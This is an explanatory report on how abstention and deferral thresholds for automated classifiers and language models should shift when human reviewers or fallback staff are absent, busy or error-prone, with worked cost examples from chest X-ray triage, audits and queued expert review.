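# Abstention thresholds and the availability of human review

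## What an abstention threshold is, and the two places where a human can stand

An automated system that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to decline. The rule is usually a single number, called the abstention threshold. The system estimates how likely it is to be right, answers if the estimate is above the threshold, and declines if it is below.

Oxipit's ChestLink, a program that looks for abnormal findings on chest X-rays, is a convenient example. According to a marketplace listing, Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, it reports and signs off the films it confirms as normal without a radiologist reading them, and sends all others to the radiologists' worklist. This clearly appeals to a health service short of radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the shortfall of radiologists in the United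 Kingdom at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report.

A system abstains when it gives no answer or takes no action on a case, whether or not anyone deals with the case afterwards. It defers when it abstains and passes the case to a particular person or team. ChestLink defers, while a plant-identification app that displays "no match" only abstains. Machine-learning researchers usually call the option to abstain a "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces its study back to 1970 and gives two reasons for using it. A case may be ambiguous, so that the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data.

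Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. In eleven studies of chest X-ray software reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), coverage ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. At hospitals in East Kent, in England, the software sorted 390 of 993 films as normal, a coverage of 39.3%, and was wrong about 3 of the 390. A much larger Indian study had higher coverage, 99.8%, and a lower error rate, with only about 0.1% of the cleared films abnormal. But abnormal films were rare there, about 3,000 in a million, and the software cleared a third of them. (Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed both sets of counts from published accuracy figures.) Coverage and error rate are not enough to judge a threshold, because somebody also has to decide how much weight to give mistakes and abstentions.

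### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow did this in 1970, and most later work starts from the result. In the version that Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs a fixed amount c, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the two options cost, on average:

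- answer: (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p
- abstain: c

Chow's rule is to answer when the expected loss from answering, 1 − p, is less than the loss from abstaining, c. This means answering when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system should answer at p = 0.9, where the expected loss is 0.1, and abstain at p = 0.7, where it is 0.3. Setting c at 0.2 treats five abstentions as being as bad as one error. The ceiling on c is 0.5 because the better of two guesses at a yes/no question is right at least half the time, so with a higher c the system would never abstain.

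Many yes/no decisions have errors of unequal weight. A missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general principle: abstain when the expected cost of the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let p now stand for the probability that the film shows disease, M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm. Then:

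- "abnormal" costs F × (1 − p), which is less than c when p is above 1 − c/F
- "normal" costs M × p, which is less than c when p is below c/M

The system abstains when its estimated probability of an abnormality falls between the two cut-offs. With F = 1, M = 10 and c = 0.2, it reports "abnormal" above 0.8 and "normal" below 0.02. An "abnormal" report therefore needs more than an 80% chance of being right, and a "normal" report more than 98%. ChestLink uses only the cut-off for "normal", because it sends everything it does not clear to a radiologist.

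A strict cut-off for "normal" leaves radiologists with many healthy patients' films to read. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous reporting flagged more than 99% of the abnormal films but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

Abstention can also carry two different penalties, because leaving a sick patient's film unread does more harm than leaving a healthy patient's film unread. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for this case. If M stays at 10 and the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 on a healthy film but 5 on a diseased one, the cut-off for "normal" rises from 0.02 to about 0.04, so the system clears more films. This happens because abstaining now protects sick patients less, and protecting them was the main reason to abstain.

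This assumes that p is the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the cases a calibrated system scores at 0.95, 95% should turn out positive (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*). If a system states 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time, then with c = 0.2 it will answer and incur an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have limited the loss to 0.2. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were significantly off.

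Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that p need not be exact, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold it lies. When the threshold is 0.8, mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 doesn't change the decision. Novel cases are a bigger worry, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence on a film unlike any it was trained on, and then no choice of threshold helps much.

### What the fixed price leaves out

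The trouble with c is that Chow's set-up uses one constant to represent several different losses. When ChestLink declines a film, c has to account for the radiologist's time, the patient's wait, the chance that the radiologist misreads the film, and the chance that nobody opens it this month. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that a constant is correct if the human who takes the declined cases has the same expected loss on every one of them, as an infallible expert would. In practice, using a fixed c therefore usually means assuming that a competent person always picks up the case.

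The other penalty, 1 for a wrong answer, rests on a similar assumption. It is the same for every error, as if nobody ever checked an answer and corrected it before it did harm.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can state c. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, let c vary from case to case and think practitioners can supply it more easily than a rejection rate. Franc and colleagues find c difficult to state when errors and abstentions are measured in different physical units, and Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, adds that the costs can change after training. For chest X-rays, the sceptics seem to have the better case. Setting c there means weighing radiologist minutes against a late cancer diagnosis, and the minutes are harder to spare in a month when half the department is away.

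Selective prediction doesn't require the operator to put a number on how bad an abstention is. The operator either fixes a target coverage, at which the system makes as few errors as it can, or fixes a target error rate, within which the system answers as many cases as it can. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes setting the threshold for a coverage target by running the system on cases held back from training, ranking them by confidence, and cutting at the matching percentile. For 40% coverage, the threshold is set so that the most confident 40% of those cases fall above it.

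Setting a target still implies a cost for abstaining. Franc and colleagues proved that the cost-based version and both target-based versions lead to the same kind of strategy, a cut-off on expected cost. If a department asks for 40% coverage and the least certain film within that 40% has a 97% chance of being right, the department has implicitly set the cost of an abstention at 0.03 of the cost of an error. An error target limits only the average over all the answers, and the least certain answers can be much riskier than that average. Neither kind of target accounts for staffing, so a 40% coverage target that suited a department with six radiologists stays at 40% when two are left.

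Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced for systems that work with a human decision-maker, instead accounts for the human's accuracy separately from c. Under the rule given by Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, the system defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, which now covers only the extra cost of calling the expert. If every error has a loss of 1, the system defers when the human's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c.

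The two rules can differ in either direction. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that has low confidence on unpigmented tumours, and a doctor who is even less accurate on them. If the detector is right 70% of the time on these tumours and the doctor 60%, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 makes the detector abstain, while learning to defer has it answer because the doctor is less likely to be right. If instead the detector is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 99% of the time, and a consultation carries a penalty of 0.05, Chow's rule with the same c has the detector answer, while learning to defer passes the case to the doctor.

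This is a real improvement, but Soen and colleagues' rule still assumes that the expert, who may be wrong, is always available. Some newer work relaxes that assumption. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the experts have limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting. In Madras and colleagues' design, the human decides only the cases that the model passes on, and the model's predictions on the rest are final. Muric and Minton explicitly make both assumptions, that a perfect human is there to handle the uncertain middle band of cases and that nobody checks the automatic answers at either end.

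### Reviewer and fallback

A human can work with the system as a reviewer, who checks the answers it has given, or as a fallback, who takes over the cases on which it abstained. Muric and Minton, like many operators, call the person in their middle band a reviewer, but that person sees only cases the system has not answered, and so is a fallback. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both roles, which makes it a poor guide to setting a threshold. Losing the reviewer makes wrong answers more damaging, which argues for a higher threshold, while losing the fallback makes abstentions more damaging, which argues for a lower one.

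The same X-ray software can be used with either arrangement. When ChestLink runs autonomously, it has a fallback but no routine reviewer. In the United Kingdom, radiation rules still require a human to sign every report, according to Nash and colleagues, so the films it marks "normal" also have a human reviewer, at least formally. Another company, Aidoc, is developing a feature that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Because these reports would be preliminary, a human could still review every film.

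Human review can also cover only some cases. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which the treating clinician can ask for a radiologist's reading, and they suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the software has cleared. They argue that once radiologists stop reading these films, the usual audits of discrepancies between readers stop too, and the hospital no longer knows how often the software is wrong. A random sample restores some of that knowledge, but it does much less for the individual patient, because radiologists who re-read one cleared film in twenty can catch only about one in twenty of the mistakes.

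Reviewer and fallback can each be present or absent, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life. A publisher has both if its translation software flags the sentences it cannot handle for a translator and an editor reads everything the software did translate. A postal sorting machine has only a fallback, because a clerk reads the envelopes the machine could not, but nobody inspects the ones it has routed. Photo software that puts names to faces often has only a reviewer, because the album's owner corrects the wrong names they notice but never fills in the faces left blank.

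A walker alone in the woods with a mushroom-identification app has no one to correct a wrong answer before supper and no one to ask if the app abstains. The app should call a mushroom edible only when its confidence is very high, since the walker loses only a dish of mushrooms if it abstains. If the same walker, still alone, asks the phone whether a companion's chest pain can wait until morning, there is again no reviewer and no fallback, but abstaining might be the most harmful response.

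## How the best threshold moves when reviewers or fallbacks are missing

Chow's rule assumes fixed penalties for errors and abstentions. The formula below is this report's own extension of the rule to cover a reviewer and a fallback. One recently published rule is a special case of the formula.

### The formula

Suppose the system answers, and is right with probability p. The reviewer's time costs r on every answer, right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, the reviewer catches it with probability q. A caught error still costs k, for the correction and the delay, and an uncaught one costs L. The average cost of a wrong answer is therefore

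D = (1 − q)L + qk

and the expected cost of answering is r + (1 − p)D.

Now suppose the system abstains. With probability a, a fallback takes the case, which costs h for the fallback's time plus eL, because the fallback gets a share e of cases wrong and nobody corrects those. With probability 1 − a nobody takes the case, and the loss is U. Abstaining costs on average

A = a(h + eL) + (1 − a)U

The system should answer when r + (1 − p)D is less than A. Rearranging gives the threshold:

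answer when p > 1 − (A − r)/D

With no reviewer, L set to 1 and A replaced by a constant c, this is Chow's 1 − c again.

The threshold can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If A is no larger than r, the threshold is 1 or more and the system should never answer. Checking an answer then takes at least as much work as having someone do the case from scratch, as when a translator can translate a sentence faster than they can fix a machine's version. If A − r is at least as large as D, the threshold is 0 or less and the system should always answer, because even a certain error would be no worse than an abstention. For a yes/no question, the system should also always answer if the threshold is below 0.5, because p is never below 0.5.

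Losing the reviewer lowers q, which raises D and therefore the threshold. Losing the fallback lowers a. This raises A and lowers the threshold if U is larger than h + eL. If U is smaller, using the fallback is worse than abandoning the case, so the operator should not have been using it.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, derives the rule for the special case in which there is no reviewer but a fallback person is always available. In this report's notation, the software should hand a field to a person when p is below 1 − e − h/L. If e and h/L add up to 1 or more, handing over is not worthwhile at any level of confidence.

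### A worked example

In this example, an uncaught error has a loss of 100 and a caught error has a loss of 10. The fallback's time adds a loss of 5, the fallback is wrong on 3% of cases, and reviewing adds no loss. The units don't matter, because multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

The expected loss from abstaining is 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8 when a fallback takes every case. The expected loss from a wrong answer is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 when a reviewer catches 90% of errors. The threshold is therefore 1 − 8/19, or about 0.58. Removing the reviewer, the fallback, or both gives the following thresholds.

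| | Fallback takes every case | No fallback, U = 60 | No fallback, U = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 90% of errors | 0.58 | always answer | 0.74 |
| No reviewer | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Without the reviewer, a wrong answer carries the full loss of 100, and the threshold rises to 0.92. If the system is 80% sure of a case, the expected loss from answering is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 with the reviewer, which is less than the 8 for abstaining. Without the reviewer, it is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the system should hand the case over.

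If the fallback is also missing, the threshold depends on U, so the same staffing loss can move it in opposite directions for different questions. The walker's question about chest pain might have a U of 60, which lowers the threshold to 0.40, while the question about the mushroom might have a U of 5, which raises it to 0.95.

The two effects cancel when 1 − U/100 equals 0.58, so U is about 42. Losing both humans therefore raises the threshold only if leaving a case unanswered is less than about 42% as bad as an uncaught error.

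The balance point depends heavily on how many errors the lost reviewer had been catching. If the reviewer caught only half, it would be a U of about 15. If the reviewer caught none, it would be 8, the cost of calling the fallback. An operator who overestimates a reviewer who caught few errors will therefore raise the threshold after the reviewer leaves, when they should lower it for any U between 8 and 42.

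### When reviewing costs something

Reviewing an answer usually takes resources, represented here by a fixed penalty r. Suppose r is 5 in the example and the fallback is still available. If the reviewer reads every answer, the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.84 because each answer now incurs this penalty.

Not every answer needs review. Reviewing a wrong answer saves 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81 on average, so review is worthwhile only if 81 × (1 − p) exceeds its cost of 5, which means p is below about 0.94. The policy with the lowest expected cost is then to abstain below 0.84, answer with review between 0.84 and 0.94, and answer without review above 0.94. As the review cost r rises, the middle band narrows, and it disappears at about 6.5. From that point on, the system should use a threshold of 0.92, the same as with no reviewer.

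*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a concrete version of the same calculation, from an experiment in which one AI model checked another's drafts. The instructions valued a lookup at 3 minutes, a full check at 27 minutes and an escaped error at 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted defects, and nine lookups caught all of them. The experiment is weak evidence about people, but it illustrates that q depends on how much time the operator pays for, rather than being a fixed trait of the reviewer.

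### Review that happens half the time

If the reviewer with the 90% catch rate checks only a random half of the answers, the overall catch rate is 45%, the average loss from a wrong answer is 59.5, and the threshold is 0.87.

The threshold should be calculated from the average loss from a wrong answer, most of which comes from the unreviewed half. Averaging the two thresholds, 0.58 and 0.92, gives 0.75, which is too low. At p = 0.8, a system with a threshold of 0.75 would answer at an expected loss of 11.9, while the loss from abstaining would be 8.

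A system that knows in advance which answers the reviewer will read can do better than any single threshold by using 0.58 for those answers and 0.92 for the rest. At p = 0.8, it answers the reviewed cases at a loss of 3.8 and abstains on the others at a loss of 8, for an average of 5.9. This is a good reason to connect the threshold to the staff rota. *Removable Defects* (2026) makes the related point that a threshold is an economic quantity that must change with the stakes, and calls a system "mis-built" if its threshold cannot be adjusted in this way.

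Absences also tend to come in spells, and the people who remain may not perform as they did before. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help them check work. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff no longer practise unaided. With the costs above, the threshold should be about 0.25 on an ordinary day and 0.90 on the day the checker breaks, even though the staff are the same. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, but they illustrate the risk of measuring q under good conditions and using it under bad ones.

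### Errors that are hard for everyone

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors can still miss most of the subtle ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 errors are glaring and 10 are subtle. If the reviewer catches 88 of the glaring errors and 2 of the subtle ones, the overall catch rate is 90%, but the rate for subtle errors is 20%.

Now suppose the subtle errors are the ones near the threshold. A small change in the threshold affects only the cases near it, so the relevant catch rate is the one for those cases. If that rate, q, is 0.2, the loss from a wrong answer is 82 and the threshold is 0.90. An operator who used the average catch rate of 90% would set the threshold at 0.58, and the system would answer many cases where the reviewer would catch few of the errors.

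The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) notes that a human expert may struggle with the same cases that a model rejects. Blurred films and ambiguous sentences, for example, probably trouble people too. Other errors are hard for a model to catch but easy for a person, such as a nonsensical translation that a bilingual reader spots at once, so reviewers' catch rate near the threshold has to be measured on the kind of case being reviewed.

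The same caution applies to the fallback, who sees only the cases the system declined. If the fallback in the example is wrong on 20% of those cases instead of 3%, abstaining costs 25 and the threshold without a reviewer drops from 0.92 to 0.75. The fallback will probably also take longer than average on these cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife photographs from the Serengeti, the model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. The paper's workload estimate uses 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult image and 1 second for an easy one, so an estimate of h taken from ordinary images would be several times too low.

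Abstention can itself change how people perform. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from over-reliance on the model but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. A value of e measured before deployment may therefore not hold afterwards.

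Deferring a set of cases to a human raises overall accuracy only if the human is more accurate than the model on that set. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated the break-even point for a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The model was right on about 93% of the days selected for deferral, so an expert had to be more accurate than that for deferral to help. In simulation, an expert with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

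Yu and colleagues then compared a deferral policy that assumed a perfect expert with one that knew the expert's true accuracy. With an expert who was right 70% of the time, the informed policy deferred 36.8% of days instead of 44.0%, and its cost fell from 1.994 to 1.563 per day, where 1 is the price of a single review. That is a clear gain from knowing e. But a fully automatic system that chose the cheaper answer, counting a missed warm day as far worse than a false alarm, cost only 0.596. The poor expert was worse than no expert at all. (The experts were simulated and equally accurate on every day, which real ones would not be.)

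### The price at which a fallback is worth calling

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from the system's error rate how much an operator should be willing to pay for a fallback. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate this break-even price in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They take the cost of the system's errors when it answers everything, subtract the cost of the errors that remain when it abstains on doubtful cases, and divide by the share of cases on which it abstains. Deferring saves money if a human decision costs less than this price.

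Their systems use conformal prediction instead of a plain confidence threshold. This method outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. The system answers if the set holds exactly one label, and a human decides if it holds both or neither. The guarantee has to apply to each class separately. When Singh and colleagues applied it only on average across classes, the set contained the true label for 30.5% of the rare, costly cases, such as frauds and component failures, compared with 92.2% with separate guarantees.

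The benchmark tests seven kinds of model on 15 public datasets, including credit default, card fraud, mammography and truck failures. A miss cost 10, a false alarm 1 and a human decision 0.5. Deferral brought the average cost per case to 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a system that answered every case using a cost-adjusted cut-off. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.340 for that cut-off, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The saving also varied widely between datasets and was 13.6% for credit default and 65.3% for truck failures.

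The break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. Yu and colleagues found the same dependence on the cost of a miss in the river data. Deferral cost slightly more than full automation when a miss cost as much as 5 reviews, but 19.2% less when a miss cost as much as 10.

Singh and colleagues' break-even formula assumes that human reviewers make no errors. They account for human error separately by charging each deferred case the price of review plus the reviewer's error rate times the cost of an error. Under their standard settings, deferral still saved money as long as that error rate was below 0.18.

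Thresholds based only on the fallback's price and skill ignore the chance that no human is available, which can matter more than either. Suppose the system is right on 80% of cases, a wrong answer costs L = 100, and there is no reviewer, so answering costs 20 on average. If the fallback takes every case and is wrong on 3%, it is worth paying up to 17 per case for the fallback's time. If the fallback takes only half the cases and each abandoned case costs 60, the abandoned cases alone add 30 to the average cost of abstaining. That is more than the cost of answering, so abstaining would not be worthwhile even if the fallback were free and never wrong.

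### Human review as part of the system

Other work starts from a required level of reliability. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose READY, a procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an AI agent. It measures the reliability of the agent and the human together, by averaging the agent's success rate on the cases it handles alone and the human's success rate on the rest, weighted by the share of cases each handles. The procedure picks the threshold that meets a reliability target with the least human work, then tests it on cases not used to choose it.

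Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. A typical audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and audits below the threshold went to a clinician, who served as the fallback. Nobody reviewed the verdicts above the threshold. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases to the clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

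Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the human would resolve 90% of the cases passed on; no clinician took part. They acknowledge that, under this assumption, no threshold could raise any system's reliability above 90%, however capable the agent. They also report, for each system, the lowest human success rate at which its threshold would still have qualified. This rate was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

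Those minimums convert into takeover probabilities. If a case that nobody takes counts as a failure, and the fallback is right on 97% of the cases taken, then someone must pick up at least 70% of Sonnet 5's deferred cases and 92% of GPT-5.6-Luna's. A hospital can use its own records to check whether it meets these rates. The conversion treats an unanswered audit as being as bad as a wrong one, in effect setting U equal to L, which overstates the loss for an audit that could wait a week.

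READY and the cost formula give opposite results when humans succeed less often. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed human success rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases going to a human rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Under the cost formula, the same decline would lower the threshold in the worked example without a reviewer from 0.85 to 0.75, and fewer cases would go to a human. The difference comes from READY's fixed target. If reliability must stay at 76% and each human decision contributes less to it, the system has to send more cases to humans. That might be unavoidable where a regulator sets the target, but it is an odd policy for an understaffed service to choose, since it adds to the human workload as human decisions become less useful.

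The audits also found that Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and that the Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. This limits what moving any threshold can achieve in practice, since raising it from 0.58 to 0.92 does not catch errors made with 100% stated confidence.

### When nobody knows U or q

A manager might fairly object that nobody has the numbers the formula needs. Calculating the catch rate requires counting the errors that got through, which by definition nobody noticed. The formula also needs an estimate of the harm to people who left without an answer, and they rarely report back.

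The objection is weaker for q, because an operator can plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Gan and Gan recommend detection tests of this sort. The test can be small. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors has a catch rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, by a standard formula that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* applies to software errors. In the example, a catch rate that high keeps the threshold at or below 0.58. However, the planted errors must resemble the real ones near the threshold, or the test measures the wrong catch rate. The result also goes out of date. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that must keep learning whom to ask as experts come and go and their areas of skill change.

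Sometimes a calculation gives an upper limit on q without any test. If radiologists re-read only one in twenty cleared films, q is at most 0.05, so the threshold in the example must lie between 0.916 and 0.920.

U is harder to estimate, but only its ratio to the other costs matters. *How do you feel?* (2023), which studied how users value machine decisions about hate speech, likewise found that the best threshold depends only on the ratio between the value of a wrong decision and that of a right one. For X-rays, it is enough to say how many unread ones would be as bad as one missed cancer, without pricing either in pounds.

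U affects the best threshold only through the cases that nobody takes. Suppose there is no reviewer, the fallback takes between 80% and 100% of deferred cases, and the staff cannot agree whether U is 10 or 50. The best threshold still lies between 0.84 and 0.92. If there is no fallback either, the same disagreement widens the range to between 0.50 and 0.90. The staff therefore gain little from settling U while the fallback is reliable, but they have to settle it if the fallback is gone.

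With several unknowns, the highest possible threshold comes from the largest D and the smallest A, and the lowest comes from the smallest D and the largest A. Suppose q is between 0.5 and 0.8, a is between 0.7 and 0.9, and U is between 20 and 40, with everything else as before. The threshold is then between 0.37 and 0.83. This range is wide, but the operator still knows what to do with every case outside it and can concentrate on the cases inside. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the American food-assistance programme, treats an unknown similarly. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the software flags, then repeats the calculation at 60% and 100%.

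*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that caps abstentions. Such a cap, or a coverage target, makes sense when it matches what the fallback can handle. With no fallback, there is no capacity to match, so the operator has to go back to judging U.

Inside the range, one of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. Suppose p = 0.7 and the fallback is reliable. If the operator assumes a 90% catch rate but the reviewer catches nothing, the system answers with a loss of 30, when abstaining would have given a loss of 8. If the operator assumes no reviewer but there is a good one, the system abstains with a loss of 8, when answering would have given a loss of 5.7. The first mistake adds 22 to the loss and the second adds about 2, so an operator unsure of q should assume it is low.

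When U is high, an operator who is unsure whether a fallback exists has no such safe assumption to make. With no reviewer and a U of 60, wrongly counting on a fallback wastes 30 on the same case, and wrongly assuming there is none wastes 22. The only remedy here is to find out whether anyone is picking up the cases. This is easier than measuring q or U, because a deferred case that nobody has opened is still in the queue.

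## When human reviewers are few: queues, fatigue and delay

So far we have treated the penalty for using the fallback's time, h, as fixed. That is reasonable if a radiologist is free whenever the software declines a film. But if one radiologist covers a whole hospital, every deferred film also delays the films behind it.

### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the cost of this delay for a language model that can pass questions to a pool of human experts, who serve as its fallback. Each round has three steps:

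1. A question may arrive. The model drafts an answer with a confidence level, and answers at that level are right with probability p.
2. The system either gives the answer or adds the question to the experts' queue, where b questions are already waiting.
3. The experts clear some of the queue, or none of it.

A wrong answer costs c_e, each deferral costs a fee, and each waiting question costs a holding charge per round. The marginal cost of deferring, M(b), is the fee plus the expected rise in all later costs from having one more question in the queue. Chow's rule then applies with M(b) in place of the constant, so the system should defer when

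p < 1 − M(b)/c_e

Since M(b) never falls as the queue grows, the threshold never rises.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, the fee is 5, the holding charge is 1, the experts have a 0.5 chance of clearing one question in each round, and no more questions arrive later. A question that joins an empty queue waits one round on average, because the experts may clear it in the round it arrives. M(0) is therefore 6, and the threshold is 0.94. A question with 19 ahead of it waits 39 rounds on average, so M(19) is 44 and the threshold is 0.56. Each waiting question lowers the threshold by 0.02. Later arrivals would lower it further, because an extra question also delays the ones that join behind it.

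The system in this model can only answer or defer, and when the queue is full it has to answer, however low its confidence. Many real systems can also leave a question unanswered without deferring it, at a loss of U. For them, a long queue is a reason to answer doubtful questions only if leaving them unanswered would be worse. If U is 20 in the example, deferring a question and leaving it unanswered carry the same loss when seven are waiting. From then on, the system should leave doubtful questions unanswered, and the threshold for answering stays at 0.80 however long the queue gets. With 19 waiting and p = 0.7, the loss is 30 for answering, 44 for deferring and 20 for leaving the question unanswered.

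A constant charge per round also fits some cases badly. A question about chest pain has something closer to a deadline, so what matters is whether an expert reaches it in time. If the deadline is 20 rounds and the experts work in order of arrival, a question that joins an empty queue is almost certainly reached in time. The chance is 59% with nine questions ahead and practically zero with 19. These are takeover probabilities, so they can be used in the earlier formula. If U, the cost of abstaining when no reviewer takes over, is 60 and the other costs are those of the worked example, the threshold is 0.92 for an empty queue, 0.71 with nine questions ahead and 0.40 with 19.

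*To Defer or Not to Defer?* tests its rule on three small Qwen models and three question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). The models answered each question 20 times, and the confidence level was the share of answers that agreed with the chosen one. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a deferral, and the experts cleared a question in 35% of rounds. The paper measures regret, which is the penalty beyond that of an ideal policy based on the true accuracy at every confidence level.

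Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on the mathematics questions but a poor one on MedMCQA. Even when all 20 answers to a MedMCQA question agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%. For these two models, a policy that treated the agreement score as the accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best policy that learned the true accuracies as it went.

Ignoring the queue did even more harm when experts were slow. In a run of 50,000 MedMCQA questions with Qwen3-4B, the experts cleared a question in only 20% of rounds. Two policies that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds. Waymo's driverless cars once created a similar backlog with their requests for human help. The two policies' regret was equivalent to about 8,600 and 10,100 extra wrong answers, compared with 36 for the best queue-aware policy. When the experts cleared every question immediately,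 the queue-aware policy did no better than its counterpart without a queue.

Deferring fewer questions to human reviewers keeps queues short but lowers accuracy. In a simulation with invented data, raising the holding charge (the penalty for waiting) from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the share of deferred questions from 49.6% to 22.9%, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.1%. The higher charge is justified only if waiting does that much harm, so an operator who overstates the harm will get a fast service with too many errors.

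All these results assume that the experts are always right. If they get a share e of questions wrong, the threshold falls by e at every queue length. With e = 0.1, the thresholds in the example drop from 0.94 and 0.56 to 0.84 and 0.46. If experts hurry when the queue is long, e will rise with b, and the threshold should fall faster than the model implies.

### Learning only from deferred cases

In this model, the system's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first. The system learns it by comparing its drafts with the experts' answers, but it gets those answers only for the questions it defers, a limitation known as selective feedback.

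Suppose a system's answers at some confidence level are right only half the time. There is a one in four chance that the first two drafts it defers at that level are both right. If they are, a system that estimates its accuracy from the average so far will put it at 100%, stop deferring at that level, and never get the reviewers' answers that would correct the estimate. A system that underestimates its accuracy keeps deferring, so it keeps getting answers to compare with its drafts, and these correct the estimate.

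In 100 runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B on NuminaMath, the regret of one such trusting policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, and it was higher in the runs that deferred less. The proposed remedy is to use the lowest accuracy still plausible given the answers seen so far, so that an unfamiliar confidence level counts as unreliable until the experts' answers show otherwise. When the number of questions rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the regret of the cautious policies grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4, while the trusting policy's regret grew about tenfold.

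A more cautious system uses more expert time, so a shortage of experts limits how cautious it can be. In the simulation with invented data, the system received about 25,000 expert answers when the penalty for waiting was low and 11,000 when it was highest. If the experts leave altogether, the system gets no more answers. The simulation keeps the system's accuracy fixed, but a real system without expert answers could get worse without anyone noticing.

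When experts make mistakes, they give wrong answers and also distort what the system learns about its own accuracy. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, and they rarely make the same mistake. They will agree on about 72% of the deferred questions. If the system treats the expert's answers as the truth, it will estimate its own accuracy at 72% and defer to an expert who is less accurate than it is. To avoid this, an operator needs some cases whose right answers come from another source, such as a biopsy result.

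### Experts whose accuracy changes

People's performance on a task also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called normal, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

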